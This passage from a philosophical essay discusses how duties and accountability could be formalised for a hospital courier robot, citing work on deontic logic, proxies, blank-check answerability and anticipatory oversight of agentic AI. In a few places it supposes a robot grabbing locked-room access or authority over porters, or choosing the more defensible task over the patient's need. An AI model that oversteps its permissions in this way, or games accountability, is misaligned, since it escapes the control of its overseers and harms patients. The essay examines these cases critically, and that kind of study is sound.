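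The agent's reasons for acting also matter. Goodin says that someone who does the required thing by accident, or because of a hypnotist's suggestion, has not done her duty in the fullest sense. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's logic can express part of this difference because it distinguishes bringing about an outcome intentionally from merely causing it.

Formal methods can therefore describe a dependable agent through its behaviour and intentions, rather than by giving it more duties. They are less helpful for describing good judgement. A perfectly dependable R will consistently do the wrong thing if its list of obligations is badly written.

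### Taking on more than one has to

Calhoun uses "taking responsibility" for choosing to do good things that nobody can demand. A teacher may take an optional course to improve her lessons. The essayist David Sedaris spent three to eight hours a day picking up litter, though he had promised no one that he would. Calhoun argues that such choices are a normal part of social life. Charities rely on volunteers, academic journals rely on reviewers who are free to refuse, and people hope that anyone in charge of something will do more than the minimum. No set of norms could require everything that would be good to do.

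Standard deontic logic treats all optional acts alike. During a quiet hour, R may restock Ana's cupboard or drive in circles, and each act is permissible to do and permissible to omit. Adding values distinguishes them, because an act goes beyond duty if it is permissible and better than some other permissible option.

In a commentary published with Calhoun's lectures, Gunnar Björnsson argues that promoting the good does not go beyond what people expect of each other. He thinks everyone already has a *pro tanto* duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to promote it. Defeasible deontic logic could express this duty as a weak rule that requires R to help whenever it can, unless a stronger rule prevents it.

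R would then have an obligation to restock the cupboard during its quiet hour, and Ana could complain if it did nothing. The rule would be harsh for a tired nurse, although it may suit a robot. It would also turn a favour into a duty, and Calhoun thinks people are grateful for good deeds because nobody could demand them.

Sometimes a person takes on a lasting responsibility instead of doing a single good deed. In *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, Enoch (2012) distinguishes being responsible for something from taking responsibility for it. People are responsible for their own actions whether or not they accept this. They are not automatically responsible for what their young children or their country does, or for consequences of their own actions that they could not control. But they can become responsible for these things by taking responsibility, and sometimes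 they have a moral duty to do so. This power has limits, since nobody today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves.

Enoch describes this as a normative power that a person exercises by an act of will. Logicians can already represent such powers with count-as rules. One such rule could make R responsible for a spill on its ward when R announces that it will deal with the spill.

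The program must also specify who can release R from a responsibility. In a social commitment the creditor can do this, but Sedaris had no creditor. If R could release itself, its new responsibility would hardly bind it, which is the problem Hobbes saw in promises to oneself. The hospital could avoid this problem by acting as the creditor for everything R takes on at work.

People can also take responsibility for something they cannot yet control. Van de Poel and Sand describe a woman who worries about traffic in her neighbourhood. She has no power over speed limits or road design, so others could not reasonably make her responsible for road safety. But she may take on that responsibility herself, and then organise her neighbours or run for the city council. She only needs to reasonably believe that she can acquire enough control.

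This conflicts with the principle that an agent ought to see to something only if it is able to, ◇[*i* stit: *p*]. A weaker condition would allow it:

◇F◇[*i* stit: *p*]

Here F means "now or later", so the formula means that in at least one possible future there is a time at which the agent can see to it that *p*. The woman's obligation meets this condition even before she wins an election.

Van de Poel and Sand hold that she also acquires an obligation to increase her control. A robot would need limits on this obligation. If R took responsibility for slow deliveries across the hospital, it might seek access to locked rooms or authority over porters, and it could neglect Mr Bell. A cautious hospital would let R offer to take on new work but require a nurse to agree before it starts.

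They also describe when taking responsibility may be morally required. The case is stronger if the problem is serious or urgent, if the agent has unique abilities to deal with it, and if the agent already has some connection with it. A programmer could use these considerations as conditions in a rule. When no rule requires R to take responsibility, R has to decide based on its goals or values rather than its obligations.

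### Where a duty comes from

The formula O[R stit: *p*] is the same whether R's duty comes from a promise, a just role or an unjust one, so R's program also records the source. The source can affect what R may do about a duty. Goodin considers an agent that is responsible for a result and has only one way to achieve it. The agent has a duty to act in that way only until another way becomes available, and it may look for one. If the agent owed the action itself, looking for an alternative would be trying to evade the duty.

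R has to go to the pharmacy counter because that is the only place to collect Mr Bell's dose. If the pharmacy starts sending medicines through a tube, R no longer has to go. But if the hospital also requires couriers to sign for medicines at the counter, R would evade that duty by using the tube. A program should therefore link each derived obligation to the one it came from, and remove the derived obligation when the link no longer holds.

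Knowing the source of a duty still does not show whether R ought to obey it. Suppose the hospital tells its couriers to ignore calls from patients who have not paid. R can derive this duty, trace it to the rules of its post and confirm that a manager with the right authority issued it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that legal and moral responsibility often have nothing to do with each other under a tyranny. Calhoun warns that the norms of an established practice can be defective, for example if the norm against police murdering citizens does not cover some social groups.

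A programmer could add a condition that a role creates a moral obligation only if the role is just. The programmer could still record the duties of an unjust role, using the operator for what an institution recognises. However, someone has to decide whether the role is just, and if the hospital decides, it is judging its own rules. Recording the source of a duty makes it easier for a critic to challenge the duty, but does not settle whether the critic is right.

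### Answering for what happened

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has examined how prospective responsibility leads to later blame. He distinguishes being accountable for something, which means having to explain it, from being blameworthy for it. Van de Poel and Sand think it is fair to ask a person for an explanation whenever there is reasonable suspicion that they controlled what happened. If someone slaps a friend, the friend can demand an explanation. If the cause was a seizure, saying so answers the demand, and the person does not deserve blame. In van de Poel's account, accountable people are also blameworthy unless they have a reasonable excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

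A person can become accountable for a bad outcome either by neglecting a prospective responsibility to prevent it or by breaking a duty and thereby causing it. In both cases, she must have been capable of acting responsibly, done something wrong and had some causal connection to the outcome. But that connection can be much weaker if she had a responsibility to prevent it.

Suppose R leaves the trolley unlocked and a thief steals the drugs by forcing open the back panel. If R's only duty was to lock the trolley, it is not accountable for the theft, because the thief did not use the unlocked door. But if R was responsible for keeping the drugs safe and never checked on them, it has to answer for the theft, and nobody needs to prove that better supervision would have stopped the thief. An engineer who translates "keep the drugs safe" as "lock the trolley" therefore reduces what R has to answer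 for later.

*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) calls for formal tools that distinguish agents who are responsible, blameworthy, accountable or open to sanctions. Part of this is straightforward, since a programmer can write an obligation to explain a late delivery when Ana asks, and Baldoni and colleagues' accountability relation already has this form. But R can give a good explanation only if it has kept the right information and can work out which parts answer her question.

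Cranefield and Oren propose agents that could do this. Their paper is a research agenda and does not report a working system. They accept that norms and commitments are important for accountability but argue that they are not enough. An accountable agent would also need to do the following:

1. Before a task, it chooses a plan knowing that it may have to defend it later. It might prefer a plan that follows best practice or includes keeping a log.
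2. During the task, it keeps a *trace*, a record of the situation at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and what happened next.
3. Afterwards, it gives an account, answers questions about it and receives a judgement. The person asking may impose a penalty, require the agent to put things right or change its rules.

Suppose Mr Bell's dose arrives at 22:07 and Ana asks why it is late. R describes the doctor's call, the travel times and the rule that gave the urgent item priority. Ana then asks why R did not get Sam to carry one of the items. If R called Sam and he did not answer, R can show her the call in the trace. If R never considered asking him, the hospital has found a gap in R's program and can add a rule for the next night.

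Such changes can cause new problems. In the earthquake scenario, the operator responds to the late delivery by ordering more frequent mapping flights and postponing the drones' maintenance. Several drones then stop working. The supervisor finds that the operator did not consult a maintenance technician and makes consulting one compulsory in future.

Cranefield and Oren do not specify how much an agent should record or how much of that record it should pass on. Ana would not have time to read everything R recorded in an evening, and some of it might concern other patients. A short summary would be more useful to her, but R would have to choose what to include and might leave out the decision that caused the delay.

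They also mention research that found people become more cautious about change and take fewer risks when they know they may have to justify themselves. Cranefield and Oren think rational software agents designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem. That seems optimistic, because they also expect such agents to avoid sanctions by prioritizing the goals they are accountable for. At 21:50, an R designed this way might choose the delivery that is easier to defend over the one a patient needs more.

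## Can an artificial agent hold these duties, or do they stay with people?

The night-shift example assumes that R can make a promise and hold a post. Many philosophers would object that nobody can have a moral claim against a robot, and that any duty to bring Mr Bell's dose belongs to a person at the hospital. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means for R to have a duty.

### Three ways of being bound

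Someone who says that R has a duty to bring the dose might mean any of these claims:

- *R behaves as if it were bound.* It sets off in time and tells Ana if it will be late.
- *The hospital treats R as bound.* Its rules assign the delivery to R, and it records a violation if R fails.
- *R is morally bound.* If R ignored the delivery without a good reason, it would wrong Ana.

A robot that learned its habits by trial and error might lock every unattended trolley although nobody had given it that duty. An institution can also treat something as bound by a duty even if that thing has no idea what a duty is. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, mention a pig that the townspeople of Falaise dressed in a man's clothes and hanged in 1386 for harming infants. The townspeople treated the pig as answerable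 for a crime, but it had done nothing morally wrong.

Suppose R's program correctly derives O[R stit: *d*], "R ought to see to it that the dose arrives by 22:00". The obligation then follows from the program's rules and facts. If those rules match the hospital's, the derivation is evidence that the hospital treats R as bound. It does not show that R will act on the obligation, because the program still has to turn it into an intention.

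It also doesn't show that R is morally bound, because the role rules apply to whatever the hospital assigns to the role. If the hospital recognised a coffee machine as tonight's courier, the trolley rule would give the machine a duty to lock the trolley. Requiring couriers to be able to lock things would exclude the coffee machine but not an automatic latch, which isn't a moral agent either.

The programmer could make the conclusion a moral one by adding a moral premise, such as "anyone who makes a promise is morally bound to keep it". But that premise applies to R only if "anyone" includes robots, which is the point in dispute.

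### Programming a moral agent or assigning tasks to people

Pekka Mäkelä of the University of Helsinki discussed two meanings of "formalising responsibility" in an abstract for the Computational Agent Responsibility project's 2023 workshop. One is to capture moral responsibility in a computer program and so create a robot that is responsible in much the same sense as a person. This would solve the problem of *responsibility gaps*, cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems responsible. Mäkelä doubts that the approach is fruitful.

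Mäkelä prefers to formalise the rules of institutions. Some of these rules create social positions, and the tasks that go with each position can be written down. This covers both what people have to do and what they have to answer for afterwards. He considers this the most promising approach to the moral and legal problems that autonomous systems raise, and it focuses on the responsibilities of people, individually or together.

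The same logic can serve both projects. In the rule that whoever holds the courier's post must lock an unattended trolley, "whoever" can cover both robots and people, or only people. If it covers only people, the hospital might give the post to the nurse in charge, and R would be equipment she uses.

However, a written rule can give a person a task she cannot perform. The nurse in charge may be at the other end of the ward when R leaves the trolley open, with no way to control R from there. Champagne and Tonkens note that people already tend to blame the nearest human operator when a machine causes harm. To avoid this, the hospital has to give the nurse enough control over R to carry out the duties it assigns her.

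### The argument from design

Mäkelä and Hakli argued earlier, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), that a robot could have every ability that moral agency usually requires and still not be responsible, because it is a product of engineering. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of autonomy, which considers an agent's history as well as its present abilities.

Whether an agent is responsible for its actions may depend on how it got its values. Suppose someone secretly rewires a nurse's brain overnight, and she wakes up caring about nothing except punctual deliveries. She can reason and control herself as well as before, but she did not form her new values and had no chance to reject them. It seems wrong to hold her responsible for acting on them. Engineers give a robot its goals in a similar way, so the robot does not seem responsible for its actions either.

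*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) restates this argument and also argues that groups of humans and robots cannot be responsible as groups. If that is right, saying that Ana and R are responsible as a team does not avoid the problem.

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) accepts much of the argument from design. Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must be autonomous and respond adequately to moral reasons, and that traditional artificial systems cannot do both. A system that responds to moral reasons only by deferring to someone else's moral judgement is not responsible for the result. R seems to be such a system, since it ranks urgent calls above routine doses only because the hospital does. Gudmunsen thinks that a few kinds of design might avoid the problem, and that the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve.

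Gudmunsen has since defended the more permissive view that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Philosophers of free will had already debated *design cases*, thought experiments about people who seem not to be responsible because somebody designed them. Each of the main replies to these cases also allows for a responsible robot, although under some of them the robot would be much harder to build. An agent's origin does not matter if responsibility depends only on its present abilities. If its history matters too, engineers may have to leave it free to develop and revise its own values.

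This reply shows at most that a responsible robot is possible. R would probably not qualify under the stricter theories, because it cannot revise the rules it follows.

The argument from design is also a weaker case against robots having duties than against their deserving blame. The manipulation may excuse the rewired nurse from blame, but she still ought to give her patients their medicine. If robots are like manipulated people, R could owe Ana the dose and yet not deserve blame for failing to bring it. A defender of the argument could answer that the nurse was a moral agent before the manipulation, whereas R never was one. That may be true, but it is a different reason for denying that R has duties, and it needs its own defence.

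### The comparison with corporations

Most people would accept that a hospital can owe Ana something, even though it is not a human being. The philosopher Christian List compares artificial agents with corporate ones because both are non-human, pursue goals and affect people's lives. He tentatively concludes that an artificial system could, under certain conditions, be a responsible moral agent as a corporation can. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems function as moral agents or somebody else has taken on the liability.

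The comparison helps most with the question of whether a robot can have intentions. As Gudmunsen explains, many theorists of collective agency think a group intends something if it has states that play the right role in its behaviour and that others can suitably interpret as intentions. Many artificial agents seem to meet this standard already. R arguably does, since its stored plan to deliver the dose guides what it does next.

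But Mäkelä and Hakli use an analogy with human groups to argue that robots are *not* responsible. They describe the standard view as holding that adult humans are responsible for their actions, while animals, robots and groups are not. Someone who thinks groups are not responsible will not be persuaded by List's comparison.

Unlike R, corporations also have people in them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that when people say a company understands what it is doing, they mean that individuals in the company understand it. If so, a company can rely on its staff's understanding, but R has no staff. Champagne and Tonkens add that people accept the punishment of corporations partly because humans eventually feel the fines. If the hospital deducted points from R's record, nobody would feel the loss. This second difference concerns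 punishment more than duty, but it means a claim against R alone would be worth little to Ana if the dose never came.

### Acting for principals

Porter starts from the common-sense view that only people are morally responsible for harm that machines cause. This view is hard to apply to harm that nobody foresaw, because people are usually considered responsible only for what they could control and know about. In one of her examples, a robot in a care home helps a resident called Tom to stand up. Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot move too fast and too forcefully, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

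Her solution is to treat the use of an autonomous system as *delegation*. A washing machine carries out settings that people have chosen, but an autonomous system takes over decisions that a person would otherwise make. The people who delegate to it are its *principals*, and it acts as their *proxy*. They start the task and authorise the system to take a person's place, so its effects are as attributable to them as if they had acted themselves. They remain responsible even without direct control, because giving up that control is part of delegating.

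Porter finds principals at three levels:

- developers, who set the system's limits and confirm that it is ready;
- regulators, who approve it for a certain use;
- whoever decides to hand over the task, either the user or a manager who adopts the system as a policy.

She allows that the *role* of carrying out the task passes to the system, while moral responsibility stays with the principals. On this view, the hospital can correctly list R as the medicine courier without implying that R is morally bound to do anything.

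The principals also have prospective duties. Developers have to consider the needs of the system's users and explain its limitations, and users have to stay within those limits. Regulators have to consider how likely and how severe an accident is, along with other questions such as whether the people exposed to the risk benefit from the system. Each principal depends on the others. For example, a manager cannot use R safely if R's developers have hidden a fault.

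In the ward example, Porter's account seems to make Ana one of R's principals, because she asked R to fetch the dose, as well as the person waiting for it. It would be odd if a late dose were as attributable to her as if she had brought it late herself. The account can avoid this by treating the manager who put R into service as the principal, rather than each nurse who makes a request.

A more general objection is that the account blames people too readily. On this account, principals can deserve blame for unforeseen harm even if they were not negligent and assessed the risks fairly. They escape blame only if the delegation served a purpose that morally justified the risk. In another of Porter's examples, Jacinta is riding to the supermarket in her self-driving car when a child runs into the road. The car asks her to take over, but too late for her to stop it hitting the child. If she was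 using the car merely for convenience, she may deserve blame.

Porter replies that autonomous systems impose serious risks that are hard to predict, so people should have a good reason for using them. A stricter standard also makes it harder for companies to avoid responsibility by blaming their machines. This reply is a good reason to ask Jacinta to explain why she used the car. It is less convincing as a reason to blame her, since ordinary drivers also impose risks for convenience, and people do not usually blame a careful driver for an accident she could not have prevented.

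### Accepting answerability in advance

Champagne and Tonkens propose that the person who activates an autonomous robot should volunteer publicly, in advance, to answer for whatever it does, even if its decisions surprise her. They call this a "blank check". They first suggested it in 2015 for military robots and have since extended it to all autonomous robots.

They compare it with three other ways of choosing a person to answer for a robot:

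| How the person is chosen | Before any harm | After the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Others choose her | Framing | Scapegoat |

Framing and scapegoating are unjust because the person never agreed to answer for the robot. A martyr does agree, but only after the harm has happened, too late to keep the robot switched off, and there may be no volunteer. Under the blank-check rule, nobody may activate a robot until someone has vouched for it, so there is always a person to hold answerable, and that person has a strong reason to test the robot thoroughly first.

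The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that it is not fitting to blame a person who is not at fault, even if she has agreed to accept the blame. Champagne and Tonkens answer that the person who vouches has some connection to the harm, because the robot could not have acted if she had not vouched for it and switched it on. She also knew that an autonomous robot might do something harmful.

This answer only partly succeeds. If she took an unreasonable risk, she is at fault for that whether or not she vouched for the robot. If she took every reasonable precaution, her declaration may give the victims a right to an explanation or compensation, but it is harder to see how it could make her guilty.

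The proposal may not apply to R, because Champagne and Tonkens restrict it to robots whose actions nobody can trace to a particular person's decisions. They regard other robots as complicated tools, for which ordinary law already assigns responsibility. R applies rules that a programmer wrote, so most of its mistakes have a traceable source. The blank check would be more relevant if the hospital replaced R with a robot that had learned its own way of choosing between deliveries.

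### Oversight as an exercise of responsibility

Kiener also co-wrote *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, which distinguishes having to give an answer from deserving blame. It concerns AI agents that carry out long series of actions with little supervision. In its main example, the leader of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. There would be little point in having the secretary if she approved every message herself, but she might notice a problem too late if she only looked at overall patterns afterwards. For example, the secretary might decline many meetings in a week, each for a sensible reason, and the leader might then find that most of the people turned away were students she was supposed to supervise.

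The proposed solution is *anticipatory oversight*. Before the agent starts, the person responsible for it (its principal, as in Porter's account) writes instructions covering what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it should hand a decision back to her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions.

The paper argues that in doing this she is already exercising her prospective responsibility, and not just preparing to meet it:

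1. Prospective responsibility, as the paper defines it, is a role-based duty to guard against harm.
2. The instructions express the commitments of her roles, such as supervising her students.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against harm *consists in* writing, monitoring and revising these instructions.

She may have to answer for harm even if she did all this well. Suppose her artificial secretary reveals a confidential draft in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The people affected may still demand an explanation from her, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. She can respond by showing that she did nothing wrong or has an excuse. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider has to answer too. Both can owe a full explanation, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

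The third step of the argument is the most doubtful. A ward manager might write excellent instructions for R and inspect its work every morning, but have no porter on call when R breaks down. She seems not to have done enough to protect Mr Bell. A defender could say that arranging a porter belongs to one of her other duties, or that deciding whether R is safe to use includes checking for a backup. The second answer protects the argument only by counting more and more of the manager's work as oversight of R.

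The paper warns that instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people treat them as a formality. It also limits its account to one human principal in charge of one or more agents, so a hospital where several departments write R's rules would need a further theory.

A deontic logic could be a practical tool for the manager. The instructions have to allow one reason to defeat another, and rules with exceptions can do this. The manager could then use R's rules to meet her own responsibility, whether or not R has any responsibility itself.

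### Who owes Ana the dose?

None of these writers discusses a promise made by a robot, so applying their views to R takes some interpretation. Let *m* be the manager who put R into service on the ward.

| View | Who owes Ana the dose? | The main obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A designed agent can be morally bound, and R qualifies | R | O(R, Ana): [R stit: *d*] |
| Institutional rules assign tasks to people (Mäkelä) | Whoever holds the relevant post, perhaps the manager | O(*m*, Ana): [*m* stit: *d*] |
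| R is a proxy for its principals (Porter) | The manager, while developers and regulators have supporting duties | O(*m*, Ana): [*m* stit: *d*], plus separate duties for the others |
| The person who activates R accepts answerability (Champagne and Tonkens) | Nobody, unless she also promised the dose | If R causes harm, *m* must answer for it |
| Oversight exercises a prospective responsibility (*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*) | The manager has to guard against the harm of a missed dose, but need not owe Ana the delivery itself | *m* must write, monitor and revise R's instructions |

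The manager did not make the promise, so she can owe Ana the dose only if something connects her to it. Carmo's rules of representation can attribute the promise to the hospital, and the rules of distribution can then pass the duty to the manager's post.

Replacing R with *m* in the formula also causes a technical problem, because the manager's choice cannot guarantee the delivery if R is another agent in the model. The programmer can instead model R as equipment and require the delivery only under normal conditions:

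O(*m*, Ana): [*m* stit: *n* → *d*]

Normal conditions (*n*) now include R working properly. The manager can meet this obligation by choosing a reliable robot and giving it suitable rules.

R's program can stay the same on every view. It can still derive O[R stit: *d*] as the task the hospital assigned it, and at 21:50 it would make the same choice between the dose and the urgent item. The views differ on whether the hospital also needs to record duties for people.

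Those duties matter if R breaks down at 21:30. If only R owes Ana the dose, nobody else has to act on her claim. If the manager has agreed only to answer for R, she can meet that commitment by explaining afterwards why the dose did not come. But if the manager owes Ana the dose, she has half an hour to find someone else to bring it.
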